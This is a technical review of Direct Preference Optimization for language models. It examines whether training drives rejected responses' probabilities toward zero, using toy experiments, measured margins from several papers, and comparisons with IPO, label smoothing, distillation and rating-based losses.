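Ma and colleagues tested their argument on 20 prompts and 20 responses, both numbered from 1 to 20. The best response to prompt x is response x, and quality falls with distance. The preference between two responses follows the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of

r(y) = −0.6 (y − x)².

The best response beats one at distance 1 with probability 0.65, one at distance 2 with probability 0.92 and one at distance 3 with probability 0.995. At distance 5, the probability differs from 1 by 3 × 10⁻⁷. The dataset therefore contains both weak preferences and practically deterministic ones, although no preference probability is exactly 1.

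The experiments used a β of 1 and a reference policy created with 300 steps of ordinary DPO. Some runs excluded 20% or 40% of the combinations of prompt and response from training to check whether DPO moves probability to unseen responses.

Even a finite optimum can give some responses very low probability here. With a uniform reference policy and a prompt in the middle of the range, the exact DPO optimum would give the best response a probability of 0.44, its neighbours 0.24 each, a response at distance 3 about 0.002 and one at distance 5 about 10⁻⁷. The reference policy used in the experiment had already gone through DPO, so the actual probabilities would be different.

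Ma and colleagues report the reward of each trained policy and show the probabilities from one run as a heat map, but they give no figures for the probabilities of rejected responses. DPO reached a reward of 4.28 with no responses hidden, 3.98 with 20% hidden and 4.71 with 40% hidden. They saw no clear shift of probability toward the hidden responses, whereas in Yan and colleagues' toy model probability did shift toward unseen responses. The two experiments differ in their labels, their reference policies and the share of responses they leave out, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the different results.

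Ma and colleagues tried a version of DPO that leaves the value of the loss unchanged but multiplies the chosen response's part of the gradient by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, which is larger when the policy already favours the chosen response. Rewards rose to 5.40, 5.30 and 6.15 in the three settings. The loss is the same function of the policy in both versions, so its infimum cannot explain the improvement. The policy after a finite run depends on how training approaches that infimum, although the table does not include the spread across repeated runs.

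### From a few responses to a language model

None of these experiments reproduces the way a language model shares weights across prompts and responses. Azar and colleagues give each response its own logit, but a language model has far fewer parameters than possible prompt-response pairs, as Gopalan and colleagues stress. The network in Yan and colleagues' toy model does share weights, but across only 40 such pairs.

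Response length also changes what a given margin means. In a problem with three equally likely responses, a fall of 15 nats lowers a response's probability from 0.33 to about 10⁻⁷, and it effectively disappears from samples. For a 500-token response, which was already too unlikely to appear in samples, the same fall averages only 0.03 nats per token, and the policy may still produce many similar responses. A model that treats each response as a single unit also cannot show which tokens lose probability.

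Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their toy model exaggerates the effects by using the same data repeatedly, whereas DPO on a language model typically makes one pass. They suggest comparing each toy response to a token, since the same token can occur many times even in one pass. This comparison makes repeated updates more realistic, but the context before the token changes between occurrences. A dataset of three labels, each repeated 54,000 times, also cannot show how much training a language model on other pairs changes a given pair's margin.

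## Measurements in language-model training runs

Researchers who train language models with DPO usually record the margin, the log-probabilities of the two responses, or the KL divergence from the reference policy. Only the log-probabilities show directly how far the probability of the rejected response has fallen.

Most of the figures below come from held-out pairs, which the model did not train on, so they measure how far the effect of training spreads to new prompts and responses. The zero-probability result concerns training pairs, whose margins may be larger.

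### Margins across a wide range of β

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preference labels. The runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, batches of 24 pairs and six epochs. Kruzhilov used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only added parameters, about 33 million in these runs.

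The main comparison covered four values of β with five random seeds each. At the first logged step, the gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%, as the derivative requires. The final KL divergence per token was 0.04 nats at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The policy with the smallest β stayed closest to the reference, contrary to the usual interpretation of β as the strength of the penalty. The order also depended on training time, as the KL divergence at β = 0.002 overtook that at 0.01 only after the third epoch.

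A denser sweep with the same settings also gives margins on about 1,920 held-out pairs. Each row of the table averages one to five runs, at the epoch where the policy separated held-out pairs best. The last column is the mean margin multiplied by β.

| β | KL per token | Mean margin (nats) | Median margin | 95th percentile | Mean scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 10 | 112 | 0.01 |
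| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 18 | 177 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 70 | 607 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 87 | 708 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 49 | 321 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 24 | 106 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 12 | 32 | 3.7 |

At β = 0.0025, the mean margin of 152 nats corresponds to multiplying the odds of the rejected response by about 10⁻⁶⁶. The margins vary widely, with half below 87 nats and one in twenty above 708.

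A policy can stay close to the reference in its own output and still change the odds within a recorded pair by a large factor. The KL divergence is an average over responses that the trained policy generates, and a value of 1 nat per token means that the policy makes its own tokens about 2.7 times as likely as the reference does, in the geometric mean. At β = 0.3 the divergence is only 0.01 nats per token, but the median margin of 12 nats cuts the odds of the rejected response to 6 × 10⁻⁶ of their reference value.

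The mean margin was 16 nats at β = 0.0005 and 28 nats at β = 0.001, although the stopping-tolerance model predicts a zero margin for β below about 0.0012 in this sweep. These margins are closer to the proportional growth expected of a run that ends long before saturation. Doubling β again, to 0.002, more than quadrupled the margin. One likely reason is that the margin became more sensitive to changes in the weights as training went on, which Kruzhilov's gradient logs also suggest.

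With AdamW, the same suppression appeared only at far smaller values of β. Kruzhilov trained the same model for six epochs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preference labels, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. In the runs with β at or below 10⁻⁶, the loss stayed near log 2 and the KL divergence stayed near zero, while the run at β = 0.001 clearly learned.

### How the margin splits between the two responses

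In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the two log-probabilities separately. They trained four models from supervised fine-tuned checkpoints for five or six epochs, with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of four. They do not name the optimizer. Their Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B runs used about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies.

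The table gives the average change in the rejected response's log-probability under standard DPO. Mouiche and Bahi do not state the dataset for all of these figures, but the Pythia value matches the one they report for Anthropic-HH.

| Model | Change in rejected log-probability (nats) | Factor on rejected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | −30.47 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Pythia-410M | −26.35 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
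| Qwen1.5-7B | −10.45 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.88 | 0.41 |

Training with the same loss and the same β therefore reduced the probability of rejected responses to anywhere from 41% to less than a trillionth of its reference value. Model size does not fully explain the difference, because the results for the two 7-billion-parameter models also differ widely.

The chosen responses lost probability too. On Anthropic-HH, their log-probability fell by 11.90 nats in Pythia-410M, 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B and 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. Pythia's margin of 14.45 nats therefore means that the log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 14.45 nats more than that of the chosen ones. These values depend on the evaluation, however. A sensitivity test in the same paper, with the same amount of Pythia training, gives a fall of only 4.84 nats for the chosen responses. Mouiche and Bahi do not explain the discrepancy.

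Their analysis of a single update shows how both responses can fall. For one pair and a small learning rate η, standard DPO changes the log-probabilities by approximately

chosen: ηc (A_w − G)

rejected: −ηc (A_l − G),

where c is βσ(−u). A_w and A_l are the squared lengths of the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights, and G is the dot product of those gradients. Responses to the same prompt often share words and context, which tends to make G positive. Suppose A_w is 1, A_l is 4 and G is 1.5. In units of ηc, the chosen log-probability then changes by −0.5 and the rejected one by −2.5. Both fall, and the margin still grows by 2.

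Rafailov and colleagues, in their work on overoptimization, give a statistical reason to expect falling chosen probabilities. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses before DPO. If the chosen responses then resemble samples from π_ref, the average of log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] is approximately

−KL(π_ref ‖ π),

which cannot be positive. Any movement away from the reference therefore lowers the average log-probability of such responses.

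The same identity constrains the rejected response when a developer draws both members of a held-out pair independently from the reference policy. The average change in log-probability over the two responses then equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the rejected log-probability falls, on average, by this divergence plus half the mean margin. The rule does not apply to Kruzhilov's margins, because the HelpSteer3 pairs are not samples from the model in training.

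Rafailov and colleagues also examined whether a fall in the probability of chosen responses harms the output. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. As the chosen responses lost probability, GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries more often up to a point, and less often beyond it.

### Whether training had levelled off

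A run might end because its pairs have saturated or because its training budget has run out. Mouiche and Bahi estimated the degree of saturation by averaging the factor βσ(−u) over held-out pairs. The next table shows how much this average fell over the first 4,500 training examples.

| Model | Fall on Anthropic-HH | Fall on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 46.9% | 67.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 43.5% | 63.0% |
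| Qwen1.5-7B | 16.2% | 21.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 3.7% | 5.0% |

The largest fall, 67.6%, left about a third of the initial factor. If every pair had the same margin, that fall would correspond to a margin of about 16 nats, and a fall of 3.7% to less than 1 nat. At least on held-out pairs, these models were still far from the region where the gradient almost vanishes.

Kruzhilov's sweep contains both unsaturated and nearly saturated runs. For the median pair at β = 0.0025, σ(−u) was still about 89% of its starting value, despite a margin of 87 nats. At β = 0.3, it had dropped to about 5%, with a margin of 12 nats. Gradients had therefore not faded most in the runs that pushed the odds of the rejected response furthest toward zero.

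Repeated measurements also show that the policy was still changing slowly after several epochs. Kruzhilov trained the same model on UltraFeedback with SGD at β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³. The KL divergence per token rose from 0.48 after one epoch to 0.64 after three and 0.81 after six. In a second configuration, with β doubled and the learning rate halved, it rose from 0.15 to 0.20 and then 0.28. From the first epoch on, the held-out losses of the two configurations differed by at most 0.005.

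Because the DPO loss is convex, the shared average loss of 0.52 requires an average scaled margin of at least 0.38. Dividing by β gives a minimum average margin of 38 nats at β = 0.01 and 19 nats at β = 0.02, a difference that a developer who watched only the loss would have missed.

More training also made the output worse in some cases. In Kruzhilov's comparison, the policy with the larger KL divergence won 49% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers, against 62% for the other policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that runs with a weak KL constraint often produced their best summaries within the first quarter of an epoch, after which the win rate fell while the KL divergence kept rising. A developer who selects a checkpoint by output quality may therefore stop long before the margin levels off.

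Mouiche and Bahi's modified loss illustrates how little the limit predicts about a run of this length. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor (the gate) that shrinks when the policy already gives that response a low probability per token. In one version, the gate is close to 1 when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is well above 0.1, equals 0.5 at 0.1, and never drops below about 0.007. Since the gate stays positive, the loss for a single pair still reaches zero only if the rejected probability does, as with the unmodified loss. Yet the rejected log-probability in Pythia-410M fell by 7.31 nats, compared with 26.35 under the unmodified loss, and the chosen one rose by 1.17 instead of falling.

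### Disagreement between raters

The most direct test of Azar and colleagues' claim would hold the model and the pairs fixed and vary how often the raters agree. If the claim is right, the margin should settle at a finite value when the labels are mixed and keep growing when they are unanimous.

The runs above would have been too short for this test. At β = 0.1, the finite optimum for a preference of 0.8 is a margin of 13.9 nats, close to the 14.45 nats that Mouiche and Bahi measured in Pythia. At β = 0.0025, Kruzhilov's mean margin of 152 nats is slightly below the optimum of 162 nats for a preference of only 0.6. These margins are consistent with both a margin that is growing without bound and one near a finite optimum, so they neither confirm nor contradict the limit of zero. A useful experiment would have to continue until the margins predicted in the two cases clearly differed, and measure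 the actual margins on the training pairs.

Kruzhilov's results on the Anthropic-HH data offer an indirect comparison. Kruzhilov describes these labels as comparatively noisy, citing analyses that found annotator disagreement and weak preferences. After six epochs at β = 0.015, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a held-out loss of 0.66, not far below the 0.69 at the start of training, but its KL divergence was 1.33 nats per token. The UltraFeedback run, with the same learning rate and β = 0.01, had a much lower loss of 0.52 and a divergence of 0.81 nats per token.

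The policy trained on the noisier dataset thus did not stay closer to its reference. We would expect this if training treats each recorded label as certain, but the two runs also differ in model, batch size and β, so we cannot attribute the difference to the labels.

### Reading a fall token by token

The same total fall lowers each token's probability much less in a long response than in a short one. The next table converts several falls into the average factor multiplying each token's probability. The last row uses Kruzhilov's largest mean margin and assumes, as an extreme case, that the whole margin came from the rejected response.

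| Fall in log-probability | 10 tokens | 200 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.45 nats | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 26.35 nats | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 152 nats | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.47 | 0.74 |

This is why a policy can have margins of hundreds of nats and still write normal text. Changes add up over more tokens in longer responses, which may contribute to the wide spread of Kruzhilov's margins.

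The per-token average can mislead if training concentrates the fall in log-probability on a few tokens. Suppose a 200-token response loses 50 nats, 5 of them from its first word. That word becomes about 150 times less likely to open a response, and every response that begins with it becomes less likely by the same factor. The other 45 nats, spread over 199 tokens, leave each of those tokens with about 80% of its probability. The change in the first word would affect what users see far more than the other changes, although it accounts for only a tenth of the total.

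### From one response to a behaviour

Developers reject a response because of something it does, such as stating a falsehood, and the same falsehood can be worded in a vast number of ways. A modest fall in the log-probability of every wording therefore reduces the behaviour more than reducing the recorded wording's probability to zero. Suppose the policy states the falsehood 20% of the time, and the recorded wording has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. Removing only that wording leaves the rate at 20%, while lowering the log-odds of every wording by 5 nats relative to the truthful answers cuts the rate to 0.17%.

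The held-out margins are evidence that training affects more than the specific responses in the training data. The rejected responses in Kruzhilov's evaluation were not part of training, but their odds still fell sharply. The policy must have learned features that also distinguish chosen from rejected responses on other prompts.

Some of those features may have little to do with why raters rejected a response. Rafailov and colleagues tested one of them, length, by fitting a straight line to the implicit rewards of sampled responses against their length in tokens. Length explained much more of the variation in reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. A weak model may therefore lower the probability of responses of a certain length without correcting the fault that led raters to reject them.

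A fall in rejected-response probability may not be specific to rejected content. Mouiche and Bahi also scored texts unrelated to the preference labels, including answers to other prompts, unrelated sentences and scrambled words. In Pythia-410M, the log-probability of these texts fell by 27.55 nats, compared with 26.35 for rejected responses, while that of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85 nats. Much of the fall in that run may therefore reflect probability moving to a few favoured outputs, rather than the policy learning to avoid the behaviour in the rejected responses.

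Results on paraphrases would help separate these explanations. Mouiche and Bahi's evaluation set includes paraphrased and reformatted versions of each rejected response, but they do not report results for these versions separately. They define the change for chosen responses as an average over the original response and its rewritten versions. The figure for rejected responses may be averaged the same way, so the fall for the exact recorded text could be larger or smaller than 26.35 nats.

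The policy would have learned something about the meaning of the rejected response if paraphrases of that response lost much more probability than unrelated texts of similar length, but not if all of them lost the same amount. Counting how often the trained policy produces the unwanted behaviour in its own samples would still give better evidence than the probability of any fixed text.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar general decline and connects it to the source of the rejected responses. According to this account, pushing down a response that is already unlikely under the policy moves probability toward the policy's most likely tokens and phrases, and the model can start to repeat itself. Rejected responses sampled from the policy cause less of this because they start with higher probabilities. Yan and colleagues, who also trained language models on mathematics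 and instruction-following tasks, report that DPO works better on pairs sampled from the policy than on pairs from other sources.

One proposed remedy is to make the rejected responses more likely through extra supervised training before DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that the probabilities of other responses then decline more slowly. Mouiche and Bahi tested this approach on Pythia-410M, and their results partly agree. The log-probability of unrelated texts fell by 20.27 nats instead of 27.55, and that of rejected responses by 23.26 instead of 26.35, but that of chosen responses still fell by 12.20.

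## Comparisons with losses that have a finite optimum

If the infinite optimum is what harms DPO-trained models, a loss with a finite optimum should do better on the same data. Several papers have compared such losses with DPO, but a better result wouldn't by itself show that the finite optimum was responsible, because a new loss also changes the gradients from the first update, long before training gets near any optimum.

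### Target margins for a certain pair

Label smoothing is the smallest change that makes the optimum finite. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed it for DPO under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). The method assumes that each label is wrong with a fixed probability ε, and the loss for a pair becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u).

The label-smoothed DPO loss equals the average DPO loss for a pair with many labels, a share ε of which favour the rejected response. Its derivative with respect to the margin is −β(σ(−u) − ε), so smoothing adds the constant βε to the DPO derivative. The derivative is zero at σ(−u) = ε and changes sign beyond that point. With 10% smoothing, the optimum is u = log 9, a margin of 22 nats at β = 0.1.

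The table compares the targets for a pair whose label never varies. The last column gives the training time plain DPO needs to reach the same margin at β = 0.1, according to the one-pair equation.

| Loss | Target at β = 0.1 (nats) | Factor on rejected odds | Target at β = 1 (nats) | DPO time to reach the β = 0.1 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | 0 | infinite | never |
| DPO, 1% smoothing | 46 | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.6 | 5,100 |
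| DPO, 10% smoothing | 22 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2 | 510 |
| IPO | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.5 | 57 |

A loss with a finite target can still leave the rejected response with almost no probability, and the targets at a given β differ widely between losses. IPO with β = 0.023 has the same target as DPO with 10% label smoothing and β = 0.1.

A DPO run that ends at a training time of 100 has a margin of 7.9 nats, far below label smoothing's target of 22. Label smoothing could still change the result of such a run by shrinking the gradients along the way, but not by stopping the margin at its target. If the smoothed loss did no better than DPO in that run, the comparison would not be evidence about the infinite optimum. IPO's target of 5 nats would have affected the same run. The margin of 14.45 nats that Mouiche and Bahi measured in Pythia-410M also lies between the two targets.

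IPO also changes how heavily each pair is weighted. Its derivative, 2(Δ − 1/(2β)), grows in proportion to the distance from the target, while the DPO derivative never exceeds β in size. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of −20 nats has five times the gradient of a pair at zero under IPO, but only 1.8 times under DPO. If IPO produces a better model, this extra weight on badly ordered pairs could be the cause.

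### Distillation from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues propose taking the target from a separate reward model. A developer fits the reward model r to the preference labels, scores both responses in every pair once, and then trains the policy with the squared loss

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βΔ)²,

where Δ is the margin of y₁ over y₂. They call this distillation, because the policy learns to reproduce another model's scores. The target margin is the reward gap divided by β, so a clear preference gets a larger target than a weak one. If the gap were 1 for every pair, the loss would be IPO, apart from a factor of 2 in the definition of β.

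As in RLHF, the reward gap for a unanimous label is finite only because the developer stops reward training early or regularizes it. Distillation therefore still depends on early stopping or regularization, but applies it to the reward model, whose scores then stay fixed. If the reward model ends with a gap of 3, the policy's target is 30 nats at β = 0.1 and 3 nats at β = 1, however long policy training continues. This fixed target gives an offline method the protection that Azar and colleagues attribute to RLHF.

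### A KL penalty in the other direction

The second remedy adds γ KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the loss, where γ is the weight of the penalty. This KL term averages over responses from the reference policy, whereas the one in RLHF, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over responses from the policy being trained. The next table uses two responses, A and B, each with a reference probability of 0.5.

| Policy's probability of B | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as in RLHF | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
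|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

The reversed penalty has no upper bound, so the loss is infinite for a policy that gives zero probability to any response the reference can produce. Fisch and colleagues justify the penalty as a form of pessimism, in which the policy should do well even under the least favourable of several plausible reward functions. Many reward functions fit the labels almost equally well, because widening an already large reward gap lowers the DPO loss only slightly, and the penalty favours those that keep the policy near the reference.

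For full-length responses, the exact penalty is much weaker than the table suggests because it weights each response by its reference probability. If the reference model assigns a response a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, lowering the policy's log-probability for that response by 1,000 nats adds only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ to the divergence. The penalty matters when the policy lowers the probability of a large group of similar responses.

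In their analysis of the optimum, Fisch and colleagues avoid this weighting. They treat the recorded responses as samples from the reference policy and penalize −log π(y) for each one. With the chosen probability held fixed, the rejected probability then stops falling when βσ(−u) equals γ, which gives a margin of

Δ = (1/β) log(β/γ − 1).

This is Kruzhilov's formula for the stopping margin, with γ in place of the tolerance s. The penalty gives the loss a true minimum at the margin where, in Kruzhilov's model, the gradient becomes too small to matter. At β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this margin is 22 nats, the same as with 10% label smoothing.

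### Summaries with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested both remedies on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the human labels and used it to relabel every pair. The same oracle scored the trained policies, so no gap between the labels and the evaluation could affect the results. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80%. In the full relabelled data, that share was 61%.

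The policies started from Palm-2-XS, a small Google language model, fine-tuned on human summaries. The researchers trained each one for 10,000 updates on batches of 16 pairs, about five passes through the data. They tried seven values of β from 0.01 to 100 for DPO and its variants, and tuned IPO over a similar range. They used a validation set to choose the settings and the model, so the DPO baseline was not simply trained until it failed.

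When longer summaries won at most half the comparisons, every method that used distillation beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). An ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias, generally did best in that range. When longer summaries won more than 60%, distillation from a single reward model did best, and again beat DPO and IPO significantly.

These gains do not isolate the effect of a finite optimum, because IPO also has one and performed worse than distillation. DPO with the reversed KL penalty is the closest test of the diagnosis, because it only adds the penalty to the DPO loss. It did not improve on the distillation methods, and Fisch and colleagues conclude that the distillation loss itself is important. A reward model's preferences are graded as well as finite. The ensemble also received information about which feature was misleading, because its designers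 deliberately varied the length bias. When the training data favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy often had the opposite bias.

A second experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness data without an artificial bias, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble distillation vs. fine-tuned model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
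| Single distillation vs. fine-tuned model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO vs. fine-tuned model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble distillation vs. DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Single distillation vs. DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Single distillation and the best DPO model tied exactly. The ensemble led by 2.8 points, a difference that would need nearly 5,000 comparisons to reach two standard errors. A finite target therefore gave little or no advantage over well-tuned DPO on these data. This finding does not refute the zero-probability result, because a tuned DPO run may have ended before its margins became harmful.

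### Squared against logistic loss

A longer run should separate the losses more clearly. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, compared the logistic loss of DPO with the squared loss of IPO on TL;DR, using a T5 policy with 770 million parameters, fine-tuned on human summaries. They tried β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each loss. They reported DPO at 0.1, where it did best, and the squared loss at 0.5, though its results hardly depended on β. They write the squared loss as (βΔ − 1)², so the target for Δ at β = 0.5 is 2 nats, the same as for IPO at β = 0.25 in the notation used here.

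At regular intervals, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the policy's summaries with those of the starting model. At first, the two losses improved the summaries at a similar rate. With DPO, summary quality peaked after about 2,000 updates and then collapsed, while the squared loss kept most of its gain.

Averaged over the last training batch, the margin was 73.2 nats under DPO and 4.7 nats under the squared loss. These figures come from training pairs, so they are more directly relevant to the zero-probability result than most measurements on language models. For a pair with the average DPO margin, the odds of the rejected response had fallen by a factor of about 10³², and the gradient was 0.13% of its initial size.

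At β = 0.1, a margin of 73.2 nats is the finite DPO optimum for a true preference probability of 0.9993, which means raters disagree about once in 1,500 comparisons. That much agreement seems unlikely for summaries of Reddit posts, so the run probably went far beyond the margin that many labels per pair would have supported. This is good evidence that DPO treats single labels as near certainties if training continues long enough, although a few very large margins could have raised the average.

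The collapse also fits the diagnosis, since it came late and only under DPO, whose loss has no finite target. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that falling log-probabilities caused it. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses fell sharply, and those of the rejected responses fell further. Under the squared loss, both fell much less. Stopping DPO at its peak would have avoided the collapse, so on this task the finite target mainly removes the need to find the right stopping point.

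### Curvature and what the loss can tell apart

Agarwal and colleagues explain the difference through the curvature (second derivative) of the loss. For DPO, the curvature with respect to u is σ(u)σ(−u), which shrinks like e^(−u) for large u. At the end of their run it was 0.00066, compared with a constant 2 for the squared loss.

Low curvature means very different policies have almost the same loss. Suppose training brings the loss for a pair to within 0.001 of its lowest possible value. Under DPO at β = 0.1, the margin can be 69 nats or more, with no upper limit. Under the squared loss at β = 0.5, it must lie within about 0.06 nats of the target.

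Their main theorem turns this into a bound on the KL divergence between a benchmark policy and the trained one. The bound loosens as the curvature falls, so it is tighter for the squared loss. The theorem assumes that all margins stay within a fixed range, that the training pairs cover the responses the benchmark policy would give, and that some available policy has the best possible margin for every pair.

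The benchmark depends on the loss. With a true preference of 0.99, the benchmark has a scaled margin of 4.60 under DPO but 0.98 under the paper's squared loss. Being close to the squared-loss benchmark is useful only if that benchmark is a good policy, and the paper acknowledges that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic than the Bradley–Terry model.

### What IPO leaves free

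IPO's finite target fixes the ratio of the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* argues that real datasets almost never contain enough comparisons to determine these probabilities, and that the KL penalty therefore fails for IPO too. The mild fall in both log-probabilities under the squared loss is consistent with this argument.

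The proposed remedy, maximum preference optimization (MPO), adds a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the data used to fine-tune the reference model. This term helps keep good responses probable, but it protects a rejected response only if that response resembles the fine-tuning data. MPO therefore does more to keep probability from moving to unseen responses than to keep the rejected response's probability from falling.

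IPO's fixed target prevents extreme margins, but it can also reduce a margin when a new label supports it. Suppose that a beats b and b beats c, once each. At β = 0.1, IPO's optimal margin for a over c is 10 nats. Adding a label that a beats c reduces this margin to 6.7 nats, because the loss now has a target of 5 nats for that pair too. Fisch and colleagues object that the extra label should increase confidence in a. In their small numerical tests, the same label made no visible difference to DPO with the reversed KL penalty.

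### Bounded-DPO keeps the zero

Some modified losses make the rejected response's probability fall more slowly, but it still approaches zero. They are useful to compare with losses that have a finite optimum, because any improvement they produce cannot come from removing the limit of zero.

*Rethinking DPO* proposes one of these under the name Bounded-DPO. In the DPO loss, it replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with the mixture

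λ π(y_l) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture can never fall below (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l), so lowering the rejected probability has a limited benefit. After that, the policy can reduce the loss further only by raising the chosen probability. For a single pair, the paper proves that the minimizer gives the chosen response a probability of 1 and the rejected response 0. β has no influence on this optimum.

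The gradients are nevertheless very different from those of DPO. With λ = 0.5, once the rejected response has lost 99% of its reference probability, the direct push on its log-probability is only about 1% as strong as under DPO at the same value of the sigmoid factor. The chosen response also gains a guarantee. If the loss for the pair never rises above its starting value, the ratio of π(y_w) to the mixture cannot fall below its initial value, and it follows that

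π(y_w) ≥ (1 − λ) π_ref(y_w).

With λ = 0.5, the chosen log-probability can fall by at most 0.69 nats. It fell by 11.90 nats in Pythia-410M under standard DPO. However, the guarantee covers only one pair, and in a large dataset the average loss can fall while the loss for some pairs rises.

The paper reports that Bounded-DPO outperforms existing methods, including two that protect the chosen response in other ways. DPO+NLL adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen response. At common settings (β = 0.1 and an NLL weight of 1), this training pushes the chosen log-probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty when the chosen probability drops below its reference value, but sending the rejected probability to zero can still minimize its loss. If Bounded-DPO's advantage is real, it suggests that lowering the chosen probability is a cause of harm.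 Sending the rejected probability to zero would then do little damage by itself, provided that the probability taken from the rejected response goes to good responses.

### Labels that carry a size

DPO discards the strength of a preference. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes three versions of the loss that include it as the rating gap g, the difference between the two responses' scores.

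| Method | Loss for a pair | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| RDPO | −log σ(u − (β/β₁)g) | infinite margin |
| RIPO | (u − (β/β₁)g − ½)² | u = (β/β₁)g + ½ |
| ML-RDPO | −log σ(u) + (g − u)²/(2V) | u slightly above g |

Here β₁ is smaller when the developer trusts the ratings more, and V is the assumed variance of the noise in the rating gaps.

The theoretical case for ratings starts from the difficulty of learning large reward gaps from labels alone. With a gap of 5, the worse response wins 0.67% of comparisons, and with a gap of 7 it wins 0.09%. A few labels cannot distinguish the two, but a few accurate ratings can. If R is the largest possible reward and N is the number of labelled pairs, the known bound on DPO's error contains the factor

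R e^(2R) / √N.

Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies this factor by about 15,000. For a deterministic preference, R is infinite, so the DPO bound guarantees nothing. ML-RDPO's bound has no exponential factor when the rating noise is small. If the developer sets β₁ correctly, RDPO's bound is the smaller of the DPO bound and one based on the rating error. These bounds are upper limits, so the error in a particular run may be lower.

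### A comparison on current-sized models

Viano and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the models' answers against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. RDPO came first in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and second or third in the others. ML-RDPO came first in two. Methods that used only labels, such as DPO and IPO, or only ratings, such as distilled DPO, did worse.

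RDPO did well despite having an infinite optimum, which suggests that an infinite optimum alone does not make a loss perform badly. RDPO also pushes the margin up harder than DPO does. At the settings used (β = β₁ = 0.1), a rating gap of 2 shifts the loss so that the gradient falls to DPO's starting value only when the margin reaches 20 nats. In the one-pair model, the margin at a training time of 1,000 is 47 nats under RDPO and 29 under DPO. Better information about which pairs should have large margins apparently outweighed the lack of a finite target.

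ML-RDPO and distilled DPO have nearly identical optima. With the reported V of 0.01, the label term raises the best u by less than 0.01, or 0.1 nats of margin at β = 0.1. Yet ML-RDPO performed better on average. The optimum cannot explain that difference, so the cause is probably the optimization. Distilled DPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the usual value in these experiments.

IPO also had its own settings, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a β of 0.8 and length normalization. If normalization divides each log-probability by the response's length, the target is 0.625 nats per token, or about 312 nats when both responses are 500 tokens long. That is roughly twice the largest mean margin in Kruzhilov's sweep. IPO's optimum was finite in these runs, but it would hardly have restrained the policy on long responses. Its weaker results are therefore little evidence of how a small finite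 target would perform.

Viano and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to changing only the limit on the margin. They added a penalty to RDPO that grows when u − (β/β₁)g leaves a fixed interval. If it is steep enough, this penalty stops the margin from growing indefinitely. The data and the rest of the loss stayed the same, and the results improved for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A bound on the margin can therefore help even a method that already performs well without one.
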